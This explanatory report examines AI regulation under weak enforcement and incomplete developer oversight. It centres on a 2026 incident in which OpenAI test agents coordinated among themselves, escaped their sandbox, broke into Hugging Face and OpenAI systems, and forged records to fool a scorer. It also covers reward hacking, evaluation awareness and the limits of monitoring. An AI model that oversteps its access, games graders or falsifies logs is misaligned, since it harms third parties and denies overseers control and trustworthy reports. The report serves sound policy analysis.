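# Whether weakly enforced regulation can constrain AI systems that firms cannot fully oversee

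## What do weak enforcement and incomplete oversight mean?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place their duties on companies, because software cannot pay a fine or answer to a court. The state gives a company reasons to comply, and the company has to make its AI system behave accordingly. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 works this way, as do the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for developers of the most capable models. Either step can fail. A company may disregard the law because it expects to go unpunished. It may also take the law seriously, but its system does something its engineers did not foresee, did not notice or could not stop in time.

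Enforcement is weak when the authorities are unlikely to detect, prove and punish a company's breach of the law, or when the penalty is small compared with what the company gains from the breach. Oversight is incomplete when a company developing an AI system cannot, or does not, predict, observe or stop some of what the system does.

Weak enforcement and incomplete oversight call for different remedies. Coglianese and Crum (2025), a legal scholar and a computer scientist who argue for flexible AI regulation in *Leashes, not guardrails*, distinguish a firm with bad aims whose system serves those aims from a firm that shares the regulator's aims but has trained its system badly. They also consider a system that departs from what both the firm and the regulator want. A heavier fine directly addresses a firm's bad aims, but it works on a well-meaning firm only if more money or care would have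 produced a better-behaved system.

### Developers, agents and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a firm that trains the most capable general AI models, but each law defines the group differently. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

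An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a set of passwords. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent can "work on a problem for you for hours, days", according to Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said in a discussion covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Agents are already ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used ones, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and agents for use inside businesses.

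A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, but only for "catastrophic" risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the firm's response to incidents, but it leaves the content to the firm and sets no level of acceptable risk.

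### Four steps of enforcement

A penalty changes a firm's calculations only if somebody notices the breach, the authorities prove it and then impose the penalty, and the penalty matters to the firm. Imposing it means committing lawyers and time to the case.

A law can be strict at three of these steps and still be weak, because the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities notice half of all breaches, prove half of those they notice and penalise half of those they prove. A breach then leads to a penalty one time in eight. The expected penalty from an $8 million fine is therefore $1 million (the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the state imposes it), so a firm that gains $2 million from the breach comes out ahead on average.

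SB 53 imposes detailed duties, but its text has weaknesses at every step, including the detection of incidents. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that doesn't notice an incident has no duty to report it. The state may still learn of the incident from others, since members of the public can file reports and the law protects employees in safety roles who disclose dangers. However, the law defines incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the July 2026 event in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, as Pho (2026) reported in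 *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Violations are even harder to prove when the firm does not fully understand its own product. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A firm could plausibly claim that it made an honest mistake about a poorly understood model, and the state would need evidence of what the firm knew to rebut that claim. The law also penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, but a breach is harder to show when the framework is vague. Regulators faced this difficulty long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of food safety, chemical accident and pollution rules, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out that when a rule calls for an "appropriate" procedure, neither the firm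 nor the inspector may know what that is. They also cite a 2002 federal audit, which found that American meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise in microbial contamination to evaluate plants' safety plans, even though they were present in every plant under their department's jurisdiction.

Only California's Attorney General may sue for SB 53's penalties, so a proven breach goes unpunished if that office has other priorities. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also publish information and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if they don't. Even for large developers, the penalty may matter little, because it is capped at $1 million per violation and these firms by definition take in more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill is meant to fix this by charging fines for each day a violation lasts.

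### Three parts of oversight

Oversight also includes predicting before release what a system will do, observing what it does in use, and having the power to intervene before harm occurs. A developer can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Prediction, observation and the power to intervene all figured in a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, which Coglianese and Crum recount. A self-driving car struck a woman as she crossed a street at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, or whether their paths would meet. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to monitor the software and take over if it failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more night-time testing. The company had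 not adequately predicted how the software would perform, the monitor's attention lapsed when it was needed, and nobody braked, although it was possible to do so throughout.

The company could have done all of that. With frontier models, some of the gap exists because developers are unable to close it. They predict a model's behaviour largely from tests before release, and Bengio and colleagues report that these tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently after release, and its developer could miss a dangerous capability.

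An agent that works alone for hours is difficult to observe because it produces far more activity than a person can follow as it happens. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 case, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after the victim, the AI company Hugging Face, had stopped it. Agents' speed and autonomy also leave people less time to intervene. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal summary of the work by Bengio and colleagues, notes that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

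Lawmakers have tended to treat intervention as a switch. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez, a law professor, objects that a button is not enough, because someone must have the authority to press it and evidence that justifies doing so. If an agent runs in several places at once, stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. He tested the idea on some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently under a protocol fixed in advance. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained were coded as having no stop. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents.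 The figures come from machine coding of reported cases, so they are weak evidence of how often AI systems in general escape control. But they suggest that new legal authority to order a stop would often not be enough for agents, the systems of most concern here.

What a law can do depends on whether a firm neglects to oversee its system or is unable to. A credible penalty can make a careless firm test at night or keep its staff watching the screen, but it cannot make a firm run a test that nobody has invented. When no such test exists, the law can still influence whether the firm releases the system, who receives it, and what access it has to passwords and networks.

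### Outcome, process and disclosure rules

How much a law suffers from either fault depends on the kind of rule it contains. Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Management-based rules require the firm to plan, technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps while it acts, and performance-based rules set results that it must reach or avoid. In this report, an outcome rule is a performance-based rule that forbids or penalises a result, whatever the firm did to prevent it. A process rule is a management-based rule that requires the firm to plan, test, monitor or document, whatever the result.

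A disclosure rule requires a firm to publish or report information. Coglianese and Lazer do not treat disclosure as a separate type of regulation. They regard informing the public as a goal that the state may pursue by various means, and they count disclosure meant to make managers attend to the harm their firm does as an elementary form of management-based regulation. A separate name is useful here because disclosure has become so prominent in AI law.

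Each kind of rule has an example in AI. An outcome rule could require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same performance test as any other car brake, which Coglianese and Crum consider reasonable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act is a process rule that requires risk management for high-risk systems to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout their life. SB 53 has a disclosure rule that requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must give the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators.

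General-purpose models have no agreed test like the one for braking. Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance-based rules suit problems where the state can measure results cheaply, and technology-based rules suit industries whose firms are similar and change slowly. They think the case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum put AI in this last category because its uses are too varied and its techniques change too fast for fixed prescriptions. Legislators have mostly chosen management-based rules too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank AEI, observes that California, New York and Illinois all built their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that under California's SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own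 risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify the claims.

Verification is essential because a process rule can fail at two points. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan, based on the cost of planning, the expected penalty for not planning, and the expected gain from the plan. It learns whether carrying out the plan will pay only after it has planned. If it will, the state needs to enforce only the planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on plans paying off. It requires firms to write reduction plans but not to follow them, and in one survey about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. If the plan would cost more than it brings in, the firm will shelve it unless it faces a penalty, and it has a motive to hide what the planning revealed.

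Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case, firms don't profit from either planning or implementation, so the state has to enforce both. They conclude that management-based rules succeed only if government can sufficiently raise the chance of detecting a breach or the consequences of one. Otherwise, the likely result is symbolic compliance, where a firm adopts the documents and offices that a law requires but carries on as before. A frontier developer has commercial reasons to make its models reliable, but much weaker reasons to delay a profitable release over an uncertain danger. The Massachusetts experience therefore gives little reason to expect developers to follow the part of a safety framework that calls for such delays unless the state enforces it.

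Incomplete oversight adds a difficulty that their model leaves out. Process rules are attractive because they place decisions with the people who know most about the risk. An AI developer knows more about its system than any regulator does, but it may still not know enough to write a plan that works.

### Four combinations

Enforcement and oversight vary independently, and both are matters of degree. The extremes give four situations.

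| | Full oversight | Incomplete oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong enforcement** | The firm can meet the rule and has good reason to. | The firm has good reason to comply but cannot guarantee the result. It may restrict or withhold the product. |
| **Weak enforcement** | The firm could comply but may profit from not doing so. | The firm has little reason to improve its control, and its control would have gaps even if it tried. |

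Strong enforcement can make a firm give up a product that it cannot control precisely enough. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic lacked information about its users, and its models had done nothing unexpected, but the same reasoning applies to firms that cannot fully oversee their models. A firm that can neither ignore an order nor satisfy it precisely will tend to overcomply.

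This report considers cases where weak enforcement and incomplete oversight occur together, and each makes the other worse. Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know, so they will probably miss whatever a developer misses, which further lowers the chance of detection. Weak penalties also give developers less reason to improve their monitoring. They can even make monitoring a liability, because when firms must report problems only once they discover them, the firms that look hardest bear the heaviest reporting burden.

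## How much of their AI systems' behaviour can developers predict, observe and stop?

A language model's behaviour comes from a training procedure that engineers write, rather than from rules they program directly. In the first stage of training, the procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and the procedure makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The weights contain no line of code that makes the model respect a password or stay off the internet, so engineers find out what it does mostly by running it.

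Reinforcement learning rewards what the grader measures, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way nobody intended. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found new cases. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, used them to change the time and was also rewarded.

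OpenAI did not want its models to learn either habit, yet it found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the break-in. It says that wanted and unwanted behaviour are hard to separate during training, because a capable agent should often find hidden shortcuts. It also says that, at the scale of its training, it struggles to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

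### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI ran both with reduced safeguards to find out the most they could do.

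*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of the agents' behaviour. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, some of the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model.

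The agents divided the work among themselves. One coordinated hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably keep them from completing their own tasks but would give the other agents information.

Agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the agents' preparations elsewhere. The only customer content the agents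 opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test. The damage was small for such a deep intrusion because of what the agents were looking for, and nothing OpenAI had put in place kept them from taking more.

The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face believes that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' raw reasoning, think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely supports this reading,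 since it accepts that most agents already had the correct answer. It adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. To predict the attack, OpenAI would have needed to foresee that its agents would wrongly expect this check.

### What tests can predict

A test covers a limited number of situations for a limited time. After release, users choose what to type, which tools to connect to the model and how long to let it run. This difference matters because, as the July incident suggests, a model's behaviour in one situation is often not a good guide to its behaviour in another.

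The break-in depended on several conditions at once. Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and some had far larger budgets than any customer can buy. A shorter test with solvable tasks and a single agent would probably have shown none of this. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That may be right, but a firm that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time will encounter rare combinations fairly often.

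The instructions and software around a model can greatly change how it behaves. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product could be less than 1% of the rate with the lighter set-up that it uses for research. OpenAI offers this as reassurance about its products, but it also means that a result from one set-up is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Customers who build their own agents on a model may use instructions that OpenAI has never tested.

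Evaluation awareness makes the results even harder to interpret. It can make a model behave better, but in July the agents knew that they were in a test and behaved worse because of it. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's explicit reasoning about how its training or evaluation works in order to get a higher score. The developer has to work out whether awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour in a test before it can predict how the model will act for a customer.

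### What OpenAI saw

The agents gave several signs of trouble before they reached Hugging Face. The chronology below follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during an ExploitGym test | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
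| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff found that the service had an intruder with administrator rights, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A security tool raised an alert. OpenAI investigated and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

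The staff who answered the June alert worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. But when the same service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, as OpenAI acknowledges. They treated the failure as a security flaw, and the repair wiped the board as a side effect.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests restarted, even though OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

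Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attacker had reached any of its data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. This was a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Perez gives a delay of four days, which matches the time since the public disclosure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

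The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face breach was triggered by the same agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. There they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that they had breached Hugging Face.

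Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an automated system that uses language models to pick out suspicious signals. However, Hugging Face could not tell whose model was behind the attack. It also could not use the leading commercial models to analyse the evidence, because their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. A victim can see that an agent is attacking it, but only the developer has the records that show where the agent came from and what it was trying to do.

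### Too much to read

Those records are difficult to use even when a developer hands them over. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). That was too much for people to read in the time, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They say the work would have been impossible without it, but that it made errors they did not catch for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

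A developer that watches its agents in real time faces the same problem with less time to solve it. It has to monitor the agents with other AI systems and decide how far to trust those systems.

Some of the records were also false. To hide their cheating from the scorer, the agents developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials, but they warn that better forgeries would have been harder to spot. But according to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before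 it came out and had no mandate to check it, so the question remains open. It matters because a firm, an auditor or a court would rely on logs to establish what an agent did.

### Can developers still read a model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. Developers can read it to see what an agent is about to do, and sometimes why.

In the July incident, the agents were frank in their reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution. Others wrote openly about faking their records. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents worked hard to disguise their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. They also found no sign that the agents meant to deceive human readers, as all the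 tampering they saw was directed at the automated scorer.

OpenAI had systems for monitoring this kind of text, but it used them mainly on the agents that write code for its own staff, and much less on research runs like the one in July. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI is judging itself in hindsight, knowing what to look for. But it is plausible, because the agents described their plans plainly in the passages that both OpenAI and the outside investigators quote.

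This advantage may not last. A monitor that reads text can only catch what a model writes down, and future models may write down less. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI also measured the rise in cheating in its training runs by searching the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed any cheating that left no trace there.

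### Stopping an agent

Stopping a test does little good if the developer misunderstands why it went wrong. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point. On 27 June, its staff considered doing so but decided against it. In early July, the company paused some tests and restarted them after closing the route it knew about, but the agents found another.

The attack lost most of its force before anyone deliberately ended it, apparently by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing an approaching limit on their budgets. OpenAI did not yet know that an attack was under way. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

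Once OpenAI understood the situation, it needed more than a week to shut everything down. On 20 July, it blocked the ExploitGym test completely, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the internal model and closely related models. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI says it is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests it had no quick way to do so in July.

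A later episode may show that a developer can detect a problem quickly without stopping it quickly. The State of California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the complaint. It alleges that on 20 September, an agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until people stepped in. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the run continued for longer after detection than OpenAI's own August plan would allow. Under that plan, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm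 was false.

### Could not or did not?

Sometimes a developer cannot oversee an AI system's behaviour because no method available at the time would have revealed or prevented the problem. In other cases it could have, but failed to use such a method or information it already had. The July incident included both kinds of failure, and OpenAI's own account lets readers tell many of them apart.

OpenAI could not have known about the particular software flaws that the agents exploited to leave the test environment, because some were new to everyone, including the software's maker. It would also have been hard to foresee that hundreds of agents would organise themselves as they did. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation.

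The general danger was easier to foresee. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that its models could do their best. A firm in that position should expect its models to find flaws in the test environment as well. By 5 July, OpenAI had evidence of this, since its staff had found that agents had taken control of a service inside the environment.

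Most of the gaps in monitoring existed because OpenAI had not used tools it already had. It had tools for reading its models' reasoning, which it extended to training runs and tests within weeks of the incident. It also had a system, built for its coding product, in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary trials on records of the incident, that system flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block an agent, because they would have hidden what the model could do, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm.

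After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. NPR's paraphrase does not make clear whether the researchers had asked for such monitoring beforehand or recognised the need for it later. If they had asked beforehand, the company chose not to do it; otherwise, the failure looks more like a lack of foresight.

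The missed warnings were a different problem, because OpenAI did observe the behaviour. One team saw agents on the internet in May, other staff identified the message board in June, and the leaders who handled the July failure knew too little about either. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company needed a rule about who must be told of such an event and who can order a halt, and better science would not have helped much. It has since begun to write such a rule.

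Some of the remaining gaps exist because closing them takes work or computing power, or makes tests less informative. OpenAI could have checked ExploitGym for impossible tasks, since the test's creators had warned that it contained some and OpenAI's own results indicated which ones. It could have given its agents less time to reason, but it would then have learned less about the limits of their abilities. It could also have monitored every research run, but that would have taken computing power it would otherwise use to train and test models. It now says it is devoting significantly more computing power to monitoring.

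OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Meta have had similar trouble. Both disclosed after the July attack that their models had broken into real systems during tests, Axios reports. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and its models had breached three organisations by the time it made the problem public on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A firm can find a misconfigured test by checking, so these breaches too seem to be largely cases where the developer could have overseen its systems but did not.

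Nobody outside the companies knows how common such events are. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had made only 27 cases public. As IBTimes UK points out, the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the state has yet to prove its claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI may be right to object to being the only defendant, but if every major lab has identified the danger, none of them can call it unforeseeable the next time it occurs.

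## What do current AI laws require, and what can happen to a firm that breaks them?

Four statutes place duties directly on frontier developers: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They require developers to assess dangers, decide how to limit them, and inform the authorities or the public. A developer breaks these laws when it skips that work, departs from its own plan or misreports what it has done. None of the four penalises a developer simply because its model broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

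The EU can impose by far the largest fines, and only in the EU can a regulator take a general-purpose model off the market. The three American laws share most of their wording, and their most unusual feature is that a firm must follow a safety framework it wrote itself.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, mainly by the computing power used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. The Commission is reviewing this second threshold. The American laws apply only from 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, so the EU's stricter tier includes some models that those laws do not cover.

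Systemic risk is also broader than the "catastrophic risk" in the American laws, which covers only mass casualties and vast property damage. The EU's term covers risks that come from the abilities of the most capable models, significantly affect the European market and can spread through products built on those models. The harm may be to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For example, a model that led employers across Europe to discriminate against job applicants could pose a systemic risk even if nobody was physically injured.

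The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, sets out the duties of providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of openly released models don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for businesses, unless the model poses systemic risk. All of these duties except the copyright policy are disclosure rules, and a provider can disclose only the limits it has found.

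*Article 55* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the duties relevant to a loss of control, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. Besides these process rules, Article 55 has a disclosure rule that requires the provider to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

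Tying the tests to the state of the art suits a fast-changing technology, because the duty becomes stricter as testing methods improve. But a firm can comply by running the best available tests and still not know how its model will behave after release. This becomes more likely as models get better at recognising tests.

The Act may also not cover some of the models that are hardest to control. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. One of the two models in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so on a plain reading it falls outside the definition. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. Article 55 requires providers to consider risks that arise during development, but this duty applies only to providers of models the Act covers. A regulator could argue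 that experiments with an unreleased model are part of developing the next product, but the text doesn't settle the point.

### The Code of Practice

Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave a firm unsure what it has to do. The AI Act addresses this with a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

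The Code is optional. A provider that follows it may use it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

The Code gives firms weaker protection than a harmonised standard would. A firm that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. The Act attaches no such presumption to the Code, so the Commission could still find that a firm that followed the Code had broken the law. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the firm has made under the Code, but the Act doesn't specify whether they should lower or raise the fine. A firm that kept its commitments could cite them as evidence of care, but they would probably count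 against a firm that signed and then ignored them.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models on behalf of the European Commission, which formally holds the enforcement powers. The mildest of these, under Article 91, is to formally demand documents or answers. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. The most severe measure under that article is to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

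These requests have force because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses them. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act's provisions
- failing to answer a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested
- refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

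The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any firm with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is large enough to matter to its board.

The last three grounds show how much the AI Office depends on the firms it supervises. The provider keeps the technical documentation until the authorities ask for it, and officials can't evaluate an unreleased or closed model unless the provider gives them access. Even that access may not be enough to investigate an incident. Officials could have learned what OpenAI's models were capable of by testing them, but the evidence of what happened in July was in OpenAI's message logs and transcripts. Officials would have had to request those records, and this kind of request only works if the firm made the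 records in the first place.

A firm with damaging records might also decide to withhold them. The maximum fine for refusing information or access is the same as for breaking the Act's substantive rules, so a firm that expects its records to prove a serious breach may think it has little to lose by refusing. The Commission could respond by restricting the model, which would be a more serious threat than a second fine, but officials would have to justify the restriction with the evidence they had.

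The Commission can fine a firm on any of the four grounds only if it finds that the firm acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its agents never left a test environment, and later discovers that they did. The Commission can fine the developer if it lied or failed to take reasonable care, but not if it could not have known that its answer was wrong. A developer that had monitoring tools and left them switched off, as OpenAI did on many of its research runs, would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

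Fines also take time. Before fining a firm, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The firm can then challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until a year later, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What SB 53 makes binding

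The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Frontier developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but the duty to comply lets the state enforce a company's own policy. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

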